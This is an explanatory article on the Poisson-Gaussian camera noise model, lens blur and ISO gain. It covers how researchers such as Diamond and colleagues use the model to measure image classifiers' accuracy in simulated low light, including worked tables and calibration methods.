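# Realistic sensor noise as a robustness test: the Poisson-Gaussian camera model, blur and ISO settings

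## How a camera records light and how a classifier's robustness is tested

The Poisson-Gaussian camera model is a formula with two parameters that describes the random noise in a digital photograph. Researchers use it to test how much accuracy image classifiers, programs that give a picture a label such as "teapot" or "fire engine", lose in dim light. They measure the two parameters on a real camera, add noise of that strength to clear test photographs, often together with the blur of the camera's lens, and count how many pictures the classifier still labels correctly. Other researchers test the same classifiers against changes that an attacker computes, and a good score on one test is only weak evidence of a good score on the other.

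### From the scene to the picture file

Light arrives in discrete units called photons. A lens directs photons from the scene onto the image sensor, which *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes as a grid of photodiodes, semiconductor devices that convert photons into electric charge. One photodiode usually corresponds to one pixel. While the shutter is open, the photodiode frees electrons in proportion to the photons that strike it. Only some of the photons free an electron, and engineers call their share the quantum efficiency. The electrons collect in a "well" of limited capacity. Once the well is full, further light adds no charge, so a sunlit window in a photograph of a room can come out as a flat white patch.

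In the sequence described in *All You Need is RAW* (2021), the camera's electronics then multiply the signal by a gain factor, and an analog-to-digital converter turns the result into a whole number. A 10-bit converter has 1,024 possible values and a 14-bit converter has 16,384. Rounding to the nearest value introduces an error of up to half a step in either direction, which *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) treats as a separate noise source with a uniform distribution.

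The grid of numbers at this stage is the raw image. A photodiode measures how much light it receives but cannot distinguish colours, so manufacturers place a red, green or blue filter over each one, usually in a repeating mosaic called the Bayer pattern. A raw image therefore holds one colour value per pixel, while a finished picture needs three.

The image signal processor (ISP), usually a dedicated chip, does the rest within milliseconds. The order of its steps varies between makers, and many of the algorithms are proprietary, but Delbracio and colleagues give a typical sequence. The ISP subtracts the small positive reading that pixels give in total darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours and corrects for the lens delivering less light to the edges of the sensor. It then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from the pixels around it (demosaicing), so two thirds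 of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are interpolated. White balance compensates for the tint of the lighting. Tone mapping compresses the sensor's range of values into the 256 or 1,024 levels per colour of the output file, and noise reduction smooths away grain but can also remove fine detail. JPEG compression normally comes last.

A classifier usually receives this finished picture, but most of the noise entered much earlier, at the sensor. The ISP can hide that noise, but it has no second measurement of the scene to correct it with. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes the results of image processing as limited by the electrical signal that the sensor generated.

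### Exposure and the ISO setting

Exposure is the amount of light that reaches the sensor per unit area. A photographer changes it with the shutter time and the aperture. Doubling the shutter time doubles the number of photons. The aperture is the opening in the lens, and photographers state its size as an f-number, the focal length divided by the diameter of the opening. Because the area of the opening grows with the square of its diameter, going from f/3.6 to f/1.8 lets in four times as much light. A longer shutter time blurs moving objects more, and a wider aperture keeps a narrower range of distances in focus. Most phones have a fixed aperture, so they can control exposure for a given scene only through the shutter time.

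The ISO setting controls the gain, the factor by which the camera amplifies the signal it already has, and doesn't change how much light the camera collects. The name comes from the International Organization for Standardization, whose film-speed standards gave photographers their scale of sensitivity. In standard 12232, on digital camera speed ratings, ISO (2019) lists shutter time, aperture, several properties of the lens, stray light and the scene itself as the factors that determine exposure, and does not include gain. ISO also notes that extra gain can restore the proper tones of an underexposed picture but leaves an unacceptable amount of noise in it.

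A photodiode converts the same share of photons at ISO 100 as at ISO 3200. People, including Baek and colleagues, commonly describe ISO as the sensor's sensitivity to light, which is fair as a description of the picture's brightness. For example, a pixel that collects 100 electrons at a gain of 1 and a pixel that collects 25 electrons at a gain of 4 both have a brightness of 100. The random variation is about 10 in the first and about 20 in the second, because the gain multiplies the second pixel's variation of 5 along with its signal. High-ISO pictures are noisy mainly because high ISO is used when there is little light.

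The converter comes after the amplifier, so the gain does not multiply the converter's errors. With the light held fixed, raising the ISO can therefore slightly reduce noise relative to the signal, but it also fills the converter's range sooner and clips bright areas.

### Shot noise, read noise and blur

Photons from a steady source arrive independently and at random moments, so the number that reaches a pixel varies between exposures, even when the camera is pointed at an evenly lit wall. The count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation (the typical size of the variation) is the square root of the mean. If a pixel's average count is 100 photons, individual counts vary by about 10, and roughly seven exposures in ten give between 90 and 110. If the average is 4, counts vary by about 2, so counts of 2 and 6 are both common, and the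 pixel receives no photons in about one exposure in 55.

Photographers call this shot noise. The dim pixel has less noise than the bright one (2 photons against 10), but that noise is half its signal, compared with a tenth for the bright pixel. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the mean signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise. The bright pixel has an SNR of 10 and the dim one has an SNR of 2. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (Goesele, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that a picture is just acceptable at an SNR of 10 and excellent at 40. With shot noise alone, reaching those ratios requires 100 and 1,600 photons per pixel, respectively.

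The number of photons a pixel receives depends partly on the illumination of the scene, which photographers measure in lux, the amount of light falling on a unit of surface. It also depends on the camera, since a longer exposure or a larger sensor gathers more light from the same scene. For this reason, *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) uses the average number of photons per pixel instead of lux. It gives the example of the Keck telescope, whose 10-metre aperture produces a far better signal in the dark than the 4.5-millimetre aperture of an iPhone.

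Goesele and colleagues supply a conversion. For a mid-grey surface under domestic lighting, the number of photons N that reach a pixel is at most

N = k · E · t · p² / F²

where E is the illumination in lux, t the shutter time in seconds, p the width of the pixel in metres, F the f-number, and k a constant that for green pixels is 1.654 × 10¹⁴. The formula assumes a lens that loses no light and ideal colour filters. For a pixel one micrometre wide behind an f/1.8 lens it gives about 51 photons per second for each lux.

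Levoy and Pritch (2018), in *Night Sight*, their account of a low-light mode for Google's Pixel phones, wrote that the phones' default mode limited each exposure to 66 milliseconds, about a fifteenth of a second, to keep the viewfinder smooth. The table applies the formula at that limit, a realistic shutter time for a phone camera, and counts only shot noise. The office and family-room levels come from Goesele and colleagues, and the street-lamp comparison comes from VentureBeat's coverage of the low-light mode.

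| Illumination | Example | Photons per green pixel | Shot noise as share of signal | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 lux | Bright office | 1,700 | 2.4% | 41 |
| 50 lux | Family room | 170 | 8% | 13 |
| 30 lux | Dim interior | 102 | 10% | 10 |
| 3 lux | Sidewalk under street lamps | 10 | 31% | 3 |
| 0.3 lux | Lower end of Night Sight's target range | 1 | 99% | 1 |

Levoy and Pritch reported that phones taking a single picture began to perform poorly at around 30 lux, the light level at which the calculated SNR drops to 10. The close agreement is probably partly coincidence, since real lenses and sensors lose light and pixel sizes vary between phones.

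Read noise is the random error that the sensor's electronics add when they measure the charge in a pixel, even when no light arrives. *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors* reported read noise of more than 2 electrons for a high-end sensor in 2020. That is small compared with a shot noise of 10 electrons but larger than a shot noise of 2. The Poisson-Gaussian model combines read noise and shot noise in one formula for the variance.

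A longer exposure improves the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) more when read noise dominates than when shot noise does. Read noise stays roughly constant as the signal grows, so SNR rises almost in proportion to the shutter time. When shot noise dominates, SNR grows only with the square root of the shutter time, so doubling SNR takes four times the light.

Blur is a separate defect from noise. A lens turns a point of light into a small spot, the point spread function (PSF), partly because the glass is imperfect and partly because light spreads as it passes through an opening. Even a perfect f/1.8 lens makes a spot about 2.2 micrometres across in green-blue light, which is wider than two of the pixels in the table. Motion blur occurs when the camera or the subject moves while the shutter is open. Optical stabilisation in the phone can counteract a shaking hand, but not the subject's movement.

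### What a classifier outputs

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and computes a score for every label on a fixed list. The usual list for ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many of these tests, has 1,000 labels. A final step typically converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. People read these numbers as probabilities, although a classifier can assign 0.99 to a wrong label.

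Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier's highest-scoring label is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the right label is among the five highest-scoring ones. This allows for images that show several objects but have only one recorded label, such as a photograph of a desk with a keyboard, a mouse and a coffee mug. In *Dirty Pixels*, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017) ran the classifier Inception-v4 on the 50,000 clean validation images of ImageNet and measured 80.20% top-1 and 95.20% top-5 accuracy. The correct label therefore ranked second to fifth for 15% of the images. Random guessing would score 0.1% top-1 and 0.5% top-5.

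### Random degradation and the worst allowed change

Robustness is how well a classifier's accuracy holds up when the input changes in ways that leave the right answer the same. For example, adding noise to a photograph of a teapot doesn't change the correct label. Researchers measure robustness in two ways, which differ in who or what chooses the change.

One kind of robustness test changes images at random, without regard to the classifier. The tester applies a degradation such as noise, blur or fog to every test image and reports the accuracy on the results, usually at several levels of severity. Researchers call these synthetic degradations common corruptions. The score is an average over images and over random draws of the noise. One draw per image is often enough, because with 50,000 images the sampling error in the average is only about 0.2 percentage points.

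In the second kind of test, an adversary picks the change. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, no larger than a limit ε (epsilon), that is chosen for a particular classifier and makes it err. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier gives the right label for every change of size ε or less, and the score is the share of images that pass. Without the limit, the test would be meaningless because the adversary could replace the image with one of a different object.

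The size of a change needs a definition, and two are in common use. Write the change as a list of numbers δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, one for each colour value in the picture, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. Then

L2 size: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

L-infinity size: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

The L2 size is ordinary straight-line distance, extended to many dimensions. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single value. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an adversary shifts every value by 8/255, which is eight brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit file, the L-infinity size is 0.03 and the L2 size is about 12. If the adversary instead changes only one value, from 0 to 1, both sizes are 1. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 permits the first change and forbids the second, while an L2 limit of 1 does the opposite. A limit ε can therefore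 be interpreted only if the tester states the measure and the brightness scale.

Testers cannot try every permitted change, so they search for a harmful one, usually by following the gradient of the classifier's loss (a number that is high when the correct label gets a low probability). Projected gradient descent (PGD) calculates how a small shift in each pixel value would change the loss, then moves all the values a short step in the direction that raises it. If the total change then exceeds ε, PGD returns the image to the nearest permitted point. It repeats this procedure for a fixed number of steps.

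A PGD search can miss errors that exist if it is too weak. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack on the same classifier at the same ε can lower the measured accuracy.

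## The Poisson-Gaussian camera model with blur

To test a classifier in simulated dim light, a researcher needs a rule for turning a clean photograph into one that a particular camera might have recorded. Diamond and colleagues wrote such a rule in the 2017 version of *Dirty Pixels*:

ỹ ~ α · P(k * x / α) + N(0, σ²)

y = Π[0,1](ỹ)

The sign "~" means that ỹ is a random draw from the distribution on the right, so applying the rule twice to the same photograph produces two different noisy pictures. Diamond and colleagues apply the rule to the red, green and blue channels separately.

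### What the symbols mean

The clean scene x is a grid of brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (the highest value the sensor can record). The values should be proportional to the amount of light, which is not quite true of an ordinary photograph after tone mapping.

The point spread function (PSF) k enters the formula as a small grid of weights. The star stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

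(k * x)(i) = Σⱼ k(j) · x(i − j)

Here i is the pixel's position and j runs over the positions in the small grid. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the blur moves light between neighbouring pixels but leaves the brightness of an evenly lit wall unchanged.

P(m) is the number of electrons that light frees in a pixel, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean m. The number of photons that arrive follows a Poisson distribution, and if every photon has the same independent chance of freeing an electron, the electron count does too, with a smaller mean. A sensor with low quantum efficiency therefore behaves like a perfect sensor in dimmer light.

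The parameter α is the brightness that one electron adds. Dividing a brightness by α therefore gives the average number of electrons, and multiplying an electron count by α gives a brightness. A white pixel, which has brightness 1, holds 1/α electrons on average, or 100 electrons when α = 0.01.

N(0, σ²) is a random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It covers read noise and other errors whose size does not depend on the light, such as thermal noise, which comes from electrons that heat frees in the sensor. Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018), in *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, give the usual reason for choosing a Gaussian: by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent errors approaches a Gaussian even if the individual errors follow other distributions.

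Finally, Π[0,1] clips the result. It replaces every value below 0 with 0 and every value above 1 with 1.

The noise part of the rule is older than *Dirty Pixels*, and Diamond and colleagues credit it to Alessandro Foi and his co-authors. Foi's online bibliography, *Publications*, lists the two papers. He wrote *Practical Poissonian-Gaussian Noise Modeling and Fitting for Single Image Raw-Data* (October 2008) with Trimeche, Katkovnik and Egiazarian, and *Clipped Noisy Images* (December 2009) alone. Foi writes a for α and b for σ².

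The 2017 rule leaves out the colour mosaic on the sensor. Diamond and colleagues argued that this makes their test milder than reality, because noise and blur do more damage when each pixel records only one colour. In the 2021 journal version, they added the mosaic by replacing k * x with Ax. The matrix A blurs each colour channel with its own PSF and then keeps only the colour that each pixel's filter lets through. The noise terms stay the same.

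### Mean, variance and signal-to-noise ratio

Take a single pixel and write u for its brightness after the blur. The Poisson count has mean u/α, and because the variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, the variance is also u/α. Multiplying a random number by α multiplies its mean by α and its variance by α². The scaled count therefore has mean u and variance α² · u/α = αu. The Gaussian error has mean 0 and variance σ², and since it is independent of the count, the two variances add:

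mean of ỹ = u

variance of ỹ = αu + σ²

SNR = u / √(αu + σ²)

Without lens blur, or in an evenly lit part of the picture, u equals x and the variance has the more familiar form αx + σ². Before clipping, the noise does not change the picture's brightness on average.

The table works through α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02. In electrons, this read noise is σ/α = 2.

| Brightness x | Average electrons | Shot-noise variance αx | Read-noise variance σ² | Standard deviation | SNR |
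|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.022 | 0.4 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.028 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | 0.037 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.0050 | 0.0004 | 0.073 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0004 | 0.102 | 9.8 |

Shot noise and read noise contribute equally at x = σ²/α, which is 0.04 here. In much darker pixels the SNR is close to x/σ, and in much brighter ones it is close to √(x/α).

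Setting α = 0 leaves Gaussian noise of the same strength at every pixel. This is the simplest noise a tester can add, but it makes the shadows much too noisy. If the tester matches the standard deviation to the table's value at x = 0.5, a pixel at x = 0.1 has an SNR of 1.4 instead of 2.7.

Azzari and colleagues provide measurements for checking the variance formula against a real sensor. Their data set contains 30 raw images of a still scene, taken about one second apart with a Samsung phone sensor at ISO 1250. From these they could compute each pixel's mean and variance directly. Pixels with a mean of 0.025 had a variance of 0.0002, those at 0.3 had 0.0014, and those at 0.7 had 0.0029. A straight line through the points at 0.025 and 0.7 has a slope of 0.004 and predicts 0.0013 at 0.3, close to the measured value.

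That slope implies about 250 electrons in a white pixel. The intercept implies a read noise of two or three electrons, but this estimate is loose because the published variances have only four decimals. For pixels with a mean of 0.95, the line predicts a variance of 0.0039, but clipping reduced the measured variance to 0.0024.

### Drawing a noisy picture

A program that applies the model goes through six steps. The example follows one pixel with α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02.

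1. Convolve each colour channel of the clean picture with k. Suppose the pixel now has a brightness of 0.1.
2. Divide every value by α to get the average number of electrons. For this pixel the result is 10.
3. Draw a Poisson random number with that average, independently for each pixel. This pixel might get 7.
4. Multiply the counts by α. The 7 electrons become a brightness of 0.07.
5. Add an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ to each pixel. An error of +0.013 gives 0.083.
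6. Replace negative values with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The value 0.083 stays as it is.

A common shortcut replaces steps 2 to 5 with one Gaussian draw whose variance is αu + σ². Azzari and colleagues consider a Gaussian a relatively good approximation to a Poisson distribution once the mean count reaches 5, which is a brightness of 0.05 in this example. In darker pixels the Poisson distribution is lopsided and concentrated on a few whole numbers, so drawing Poisson counts is safer for simulating very dim scenes.

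The blur has to come before the noise because the lens acts on the light before the sensor counts it. The PSF gives the probability that a photon from a point in the scene lands on each pixel. If the number of photons follows a Poisson distribution and each photon lands independently, the counts in separate pixels are still independent and Poisson-distributed. The blur changes only their means, from x/α to (k * x)/α, the expression inside P.

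Adding the noise before the blur would smooth out much of the noise. For example, a blur that averages nine equally weighted pixels would cut the noise's standard deviation to a third and raise the SNR at a brightness of 0.5 from 6.8 to about 20. The blur would also make the errors in neighbouring pixels similar, so the fine grain of a raw image would turn into soft blotches.

Applying the blur before the noise also puts the right amount of noise around bright objects. A lens spills some light from a street lamp onto the dark wall beside it, and this light has shot noise. If a black pixel receives a spill of 0.2, its standard deviation rises from 0.02 to √(0.002 + 0.0004) = 0.049. A program that calculated the noise from the sharp picture would miss this increase.

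### What clipping does

Clipping changes a pixel's average brightness and the size of its noise. In a completely black pixel with σ = 0.02, half of the random errors are negative. Clipping turns these into 0 and leaves the positive errors unchanged, so the average rises from 0 to about 0.4σ, or 0.008, which is two brightness steps in an 8-bit file. The standard deviation falls from 0.020 to 0.012.

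At the bright end of the scale, clipping removes the positive errors. With α = 0.01, a pixel with a true brightness of 1 averages 0.96 after clipping, and its standard deviation falls from 0.102 to 0.060. Clipping has practically no effect on a mid-grey pixel, because at x = 0.5 both limits are almost seven standard deviations away.

Foi's papers on clipped noise treat this exactly, using the Gaussian approximation to the electron count. Write s = √(αu + σ²) for the standard deviation before clipping, φ for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for the area under it to the left of a given point. In the form that Azzari and colleagues give, the mean after clipping is

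mean of y = u · Φ(u/s) − (u − 1) · Φ((u − 1)/s) + s · φ(u/s) − s · φ((u − 1)/s)

Φ((u − 1)/s) is the probability that the unclipped value exceeds 1, and 1 − Φ(u/s) is the probability that it is negative. The variance after clipping is the mean of y² minus the square of the mean of y, where

mean of y² = (u² + s²) · Φ(u/s) − (u² + s² − 1) · Φ((u − 1)/s) + s · u · φ(u/s) − s · (u + 1) · φ((u − 1)/s)

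These formulas account for the variance of the bright pixels in the banana photographs. If the variance before clipping follows the straight line with slope 0.004 and intercept 0.0001, a pixel that averages 0.95 after clipping should have a variance of 0.0024, which is what Azzari and colleagues measured. The exact match is partly luck, because the line comes from rounded numbers, but the correction is clearly about the right size.

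Clipping also changes the shape of the noise distribution. Boracchi and Foi (2008), in *Multiframe Raw-Data Denoising*, describe clipped noise as a bell curve with its tails cut off at 0 and 1 and the missing probability placed at exactly those two values. In the example, half of all black pixels have a value of exactly 0.

Boracchi and Foi's method can partly undo clipping. It first removes the noise, which leaves an estimate of each pixel's average after clipping, and then converts this average into the brightness that would have produced it. The method can recover differences in brightness above the sensor's limit. With α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, an area with a true brightness of 1 averages 0.96 after clipping, while one with a true brightness of 1.1 averages 0.99. Without noise, both areas would have a value of 1 after clipping.

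Whether a real sensor clips at black depends on its pedestal, a constant that many cameras add to every reading and subtract later. A pedestal several times larger than σ preserves the negative errors unless later processing subtracts the pedestal and discards negative results. The pedestal also affects the fitted parameters. Only the part of the reading above the pedestal p comes from light, so if p is still in the data, the variance is α(x − p) + σ² and the line's intercept is σ² − αp. The intercept can be negative, so Boracchi and Foi allow negative values of b.

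### ISO as gain

The ISO setting enters the model through the gain, written θ (theta). Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Supplemental Information Dirty Pixels*, follow Foi in separating the Gaussian noise that arises before or in the amplifier from the noise that arises after it. Let x₀ and α₀ be the brightness and the shot-noise parameter at a gain of 1. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the earlier Gaussian noise, also at a gain of 1, and σ₂ that of the later noise. Then

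x = θ · x₀

α = θ · α₀

σ² = θ² · σ₁² + σ₂²

Doubling the gain doubles the brightness each electron adds, so α doubles. It also doubles the Gaussian noise added before the amplifier, which quadruples that noise's variance. This is why the gain appears squared in the third line. The variance of noise added after the amplifier does not change.

When Diamond and colleagues calibrated their cameras, they found that they could ignore σ₂ to a good approximation. Both parameters are then proportional to the gain: α = θα₀ and σ = θσ₁.

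The next table starts from a pixel with x = 0.1, α = 0.01 and σ = 0.02, and changes the light, the gain or both.

| Change | Average electrons | Brightness | α | σ | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.7 |
| Double the gain | 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.7 |
| Halve the light | 5 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.7 |
| Halve the light and double the gain | 5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.7 |

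Doubling the gain at fixed light multiplies the variance by four, since αx + σ² becomes (2α)(2x) + (2σ)² = 4(αx + σ²). The standard deviation doubles along with the signal, so the SNR stays at 2.7. This holds only if the pixel does not clip. A pixel at 0.6 would reach 1.2 at the higher gain and clip, losing detail.

Halving the light lowers the SNR to 1.7, and extra gain then restores the brightness but not the SNR.

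Simulated low-light tests usually follow the last row of the table. The clean photograph x stays the same at every light level, and the tester makes the scene "darker" by raising α and σ. Diamond and colleagues explain in the journal version that less light increases α, while a higher ISO keeps the range of brightness constant. At a fixed ISO, however, less light would lower x and leave α unchanged. These tests therefore give a classifier noisier pictures of normal brightness, and do not measure any difficulty it might have with dark pictures.

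Under this convention, read noise grows relative to shot noise as ISO increases. Raising ISO from 100 to 3200 multiplies the gain by 32. At constant picture brightness, this multiplies the standard deviation of the shot noise by √32, or about 5.7, and that of the read noise by 32. Total noise increases most in shadows, where read noise is already a larger share of the total.

Raising the gain improves the SNR a little if some noise arises after the amplifier. In the example, if half of the read-noise variance of 0.0004 arises before amplification and half after, doubling the gain at fixed light raises the signal from 0.1 to 0.2 and the total variance from 0.0014 to 0.0050. The SNR therefore rises from 2.67 to 2.83. More gain could bring it close to 2.89, its value without the later noise, but no higher. If the light halves as the gain doubles, the SNR is 1.8, compared with 1.7 when all the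 read noise arises before the amplifier.

The converter's rounding error is one source of later noise. Its variance is one twelfth of the squared step size, which for a 10-bit converter means a standard deviation of about 0.0003 on the 0-to-1 scale. This is tiny compared with a σ of 0.02, but it can matter at low ISO, where σ is much smaller.

Real cameras do not always follow the proportional rule for brightness. Anaya and Barbu (2014), in *RENOIR*, tried to match short, high-ISO raw exposures to long exposures at ISO 100 by multiplying each picture by a single number. The relation was not linear for some high-ISO pictures or for a Nexus 5 phone, although they suspected that too little light may have caused the phone's result. A tester who measures α and σ at only one ISO setting and calculates the values for other settings should therefore check the result at a second setting.

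### Measuring α and σ

A tester can also choose α and σ freely. Boracchi and Foi used α = 1/200 with σ = 10/255 in their synthetic experiments, and then α = 1/800 with σ = 5/255. Quartering α and halving σ cuts the noise's standard deviation in half at every brightness, which is convenient for comparing methods. But if all the Gaussian noise arises before amplification, changing the ISO can't take a camera from one pair to the other, because ISO multiplies both parameters by the same factor. To simulate a particular camera, a tester needs pairs of values that the camera produces.

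Diamond and colleagues obtained such pairs by photographing a chart of different grey patches at several gain settings. They switched off automatic white balance, which would have changed the noise parameters by multiplying the colour channels by different factors.

All pixels in an evenly lit patch should have the same true brightness, so the differences between them come from noise. Each patch gives one mean and one variance, and plotting variance against mean for several patches gives the line αx + σ². Suppose a patch with mean 0.2 has a variance of 0.0024 and a patch with mean 0.6 has a variance of 0.0064. The slope is 0.0040/0.4 = 0.01, which is α. Extending the line to x = 0 gives σ² = 0.0004, so σ is 0.02.

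One photograph of a large, evenly lit patch can replace thousands of photographs of a single pixel, because each pixel in the patch provides a separate reading. According to a formula from Azzari and colleagues, the relative error of a standard deviation calculated from n readings is about 1/√(2n) for Gaussian noise. Photographing a single pixel 30 times therefore gives an error of 13%, while one photograph of a 100 by 100 pixel patch gives an error of 0.7%. If one side of the patch is brighter than the other, the difference adds to the variance and looks like noise.

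The calculation has to allow for clipping, which would leave a white patch in the example with a mean of 0.96 and a variance of only 0.0035. A straight line from the patch at 0.2 to this one would have a slope of 0.0015, less than a sixth of the true α. Diamond and colleagues used Foi's 2009 method, which fits the curve for clipped noise and recovers the parameters of the unclipped noise from it.

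Repeating the measurement at several gains separates the sources of Gaussian noise. On a graph of σ² against θ², noise from before the amplifier determines the slope and noise from after it determines the intercept. Diamond and colleagues published curves for the rear camera of a Nexus 6P phone at ISO 100, 800 and 3200, on a graph whose vertical axis ends at a standard deviation of 0.08. The worked example with α = 0.01 reaches 0.10 at full brightness, so it appears somewhat noisier than this phone at ISO 3200.

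Boracchi and Foi estimated a and b without a chart, from a single noisy photograph of an ordinary scene, using the automatic method from Foi's 2008 paper. The method groups pixels that seem to share the same underlying brightness and uses the groups in place of grey patches. It can therefore estimate the noise in a picture from an unknown camera, but if it groups pixels wrongly, it counts real detail as noise. A chart avoids this problem because its patches are known to be uniform.

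### Measuring the blur

To measure the PSF, Diamond and colleagues printed a chart of random cells, each equally likely to be black or white. A uniform grey patch would not work, because it looks the same blurred or sharp. The random pattern contains detail at every scale and in every direction, so each weight in the PSF affects the photograph differently. They also added some checkerboard corners, which are easy to locate precisely, and lit the chart so that no pixel clipped.

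The corners show where each part of the printed pattern appears in the photograph, including any lens distortion. The researchers used these positions to compute how the photograph would have looked without blur. They then adjusted this sharp version to account for the lens delivering less light towards the edges of the picture. The remaining difference between the sharp version and the photograph should come from blur, the colour mosaic and noise.

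They then looked for the weights that best turn the sharp version into the photograph. Let yₙ be the n-th photograph of the chart and Uₙ a matrix built from its sharp version, so that Uₙk is the sharp version blurred by k. The PSF is the solution to

minimise Σₙ ‖Uₙk − yₙ‖² with every weight in k at least 0

Minimizing the sum of the squared differences is the standard method of least squares. The weights must not be negative because a lens cannot deliver a negative amount of light. This constraint also prevents the solution from imitating the noise with large positive and negative weights that cancel one another.

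Diamond and colleagues used ten photographs and solved the problem separately for each colour channel. Even a small block gives far more equations than unknowns, so the noise largely averages out. For example, a PSF of 15 by 15 weights has 225 unknowns, while a block of 100 by 100 pixels gives 10,000 equations per photograph.

Lenses are usually sharper in the centre than at the edges, so one PSF can't describe the blur across a camera's whole field of view. Diamond and colleagues divided the field of view into non-overlapping blocks and estimated a PSF for each. In the model, these PSFs are the same at every ISO setting because amplification happens after the light passes through the lens. A tester can therefore combine any measured blur with any measured noise level.

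The 2017 paper describes the simulated camera in its own test as a Nexus 5. The PSFs do come from a Nexus 5, but the light levels rely on noise curves from the Nexus 6P. The two phones have different sensors, so the simulation represents a plausible phone of that period better than it represents either model.

For the classifier test they selected three PSFs, one each from the centre of the picture, partway out and the periphery, and applied each to entire test photographs. In a real photograph the blur would change from block to block, so a test picture with the periphery PSF corresponds to an object cropped from near the edge of the frame and classified on its own.

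## A classifier tested through a simulated phone camera

In 2017, Diamond and colleagues used the camera model to measure how often a classifier mislabels phone pictures taken in poor light. They tested Inception-v4, a large classifier trained on clean ImageNet photographs, without modifying it. They passed the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through the simulated camera and counted the correct labels.

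They used six light levels, doubling from 3 to 96 lux, and a noise-free condition for comparison. In each of these seven conditions, they either left out the lens blur or applied one of the three measured PSFs (centre, off-axis or periphery). That makes 28 versions of the validation set, or 1.4 million pictures.

Because the noisy copies are simulated from labeled photographs, nobody has to label them. Every condition also contains the same teapots and fire engines, so a drop in accuracy between two conditions can't come from harder subjects.

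### Accuracy by light level and blur

The table gives the top-1 accuracy that Diamond and colleagues measured.

| Blur | 3 lux | 6 lux | 12 lux | 24 lux | 48 lux | 96 lux | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.54% | 63.57% | 71.27% | 75.03% | 76.97% | 78.10% | 80.20% |
| Centre | 47.37% | 64.01% | 71.49% | 74.88% | 76.49% | 77.24% | 78.02% |
| Off-axis | 43.68% | 61.07% | 69.38% | 73.10% | 74.77% | 75.52% | 76.46% |
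| Periphery | 19.65% | 37.69% | 53.29% | 61.58% | 64.92% | 66.38% | 67.57% |

Without blur, the classifier loses only 2 points at 96 lux but 35 points at 3 lux. Most of that loss occurs below 12 lux. Raising the light level from 3 to 6 lux restores 18 points, from 6 to 12 lux about 8, and from 48 to 96 lux only 1.

In a noise-free picture, lens blur lowers accuracy by about 2 points at the centre and nearly 13 at the periphery. An object near the edge of the frame can therefore be harder to classify in perfect light than one in the centre at 24 lux.

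In dim light, noise and strong blur together lower accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. At 3 lux, noise alone costs 34.7 points and periphery blur alone costs 12.6. If the losses added up, accuracy would be about 33%, but the classifier scored 19.65%. The extra loss is about 1 point at 24 lux, 5 at 12 lux and 13 at both 6 and 3 lux. At 96 lux, the measured accuracy of 66.38% is slightly above the 65.5% predicted by adding the losses.

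A plausible reason is that the lens blurs fine detail before the sensor adds noise, so the blur weakens the detail but barely reduces the noise. In bright light a classifier can still use the faint detail, but in dim light the noise covers it.

At 3 lux, however, the classifier did better with the centre PSF (47.37%) than with no blur (45.54%). The sampling error of each figure is about 0.2 points, so this gap of 1.8 points is too large to be chance. The gaps at 6 and 12 lux, 0.4 and 0.2 points, could well be chance. Any explanation for the gain at 3 lux is a guess. A slight blur might remove fine texture that Inception-v4 can no longer distinguish from noise at this light level, leaving outlines that it recognises more reliably. The gain might also come from reduced clipping, because blur pulls extreme brightness values towards their neighbours. The results in the table are not enough to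 tell which explanation is right.

Top-5 accuracy fell less than top-1 accuracy. At 3 lux without blur, the correct label was among the classifier's five highest-ranked labels for 68.53% of images, compared with 95.20% for clean photographs. Adding periphery blur reduced this to 35.50%.

### Denoising and retraining

Diamond and colleagues tried denoising the pictures before classifying them, using BM3D, a standard program that groups similar blocks of pixels and filters them together. In their example phone photographs taken in dim light, the noise was too strong for BM3D, and the unchanged Inception-v4 still gave the wrong labels.

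A picture can look cleaner to a person and still be harder to classify. When noise is strong, a denoiser cannot reliably distinguish it from the texture of fur or fabric, so it smooths away both. In one example from Diamond and colleagues, a classifier mistook a Samoyed, a white dog, for a Maltese after conventional processing blurred the details that distinguish the two breeds. The Maltese is much smaller, with a shorter snout and a thinner coat.

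The other remedy is to retrain the classifier. In fine-tuning, a classifier already trained on clean pictures continues training on new ones, here simulated noisy photographs with their original labels. Diamond and colleagues also trained a denoiser and the classifier together as a single network, which gave their best results.

### How the joint network works

The 2021 journal version describes the joint design most fully. Diamond and colleagues call the denoising part an Anscombe network, after the Anscombe transform, which makes the noise equally strong at every brightness.

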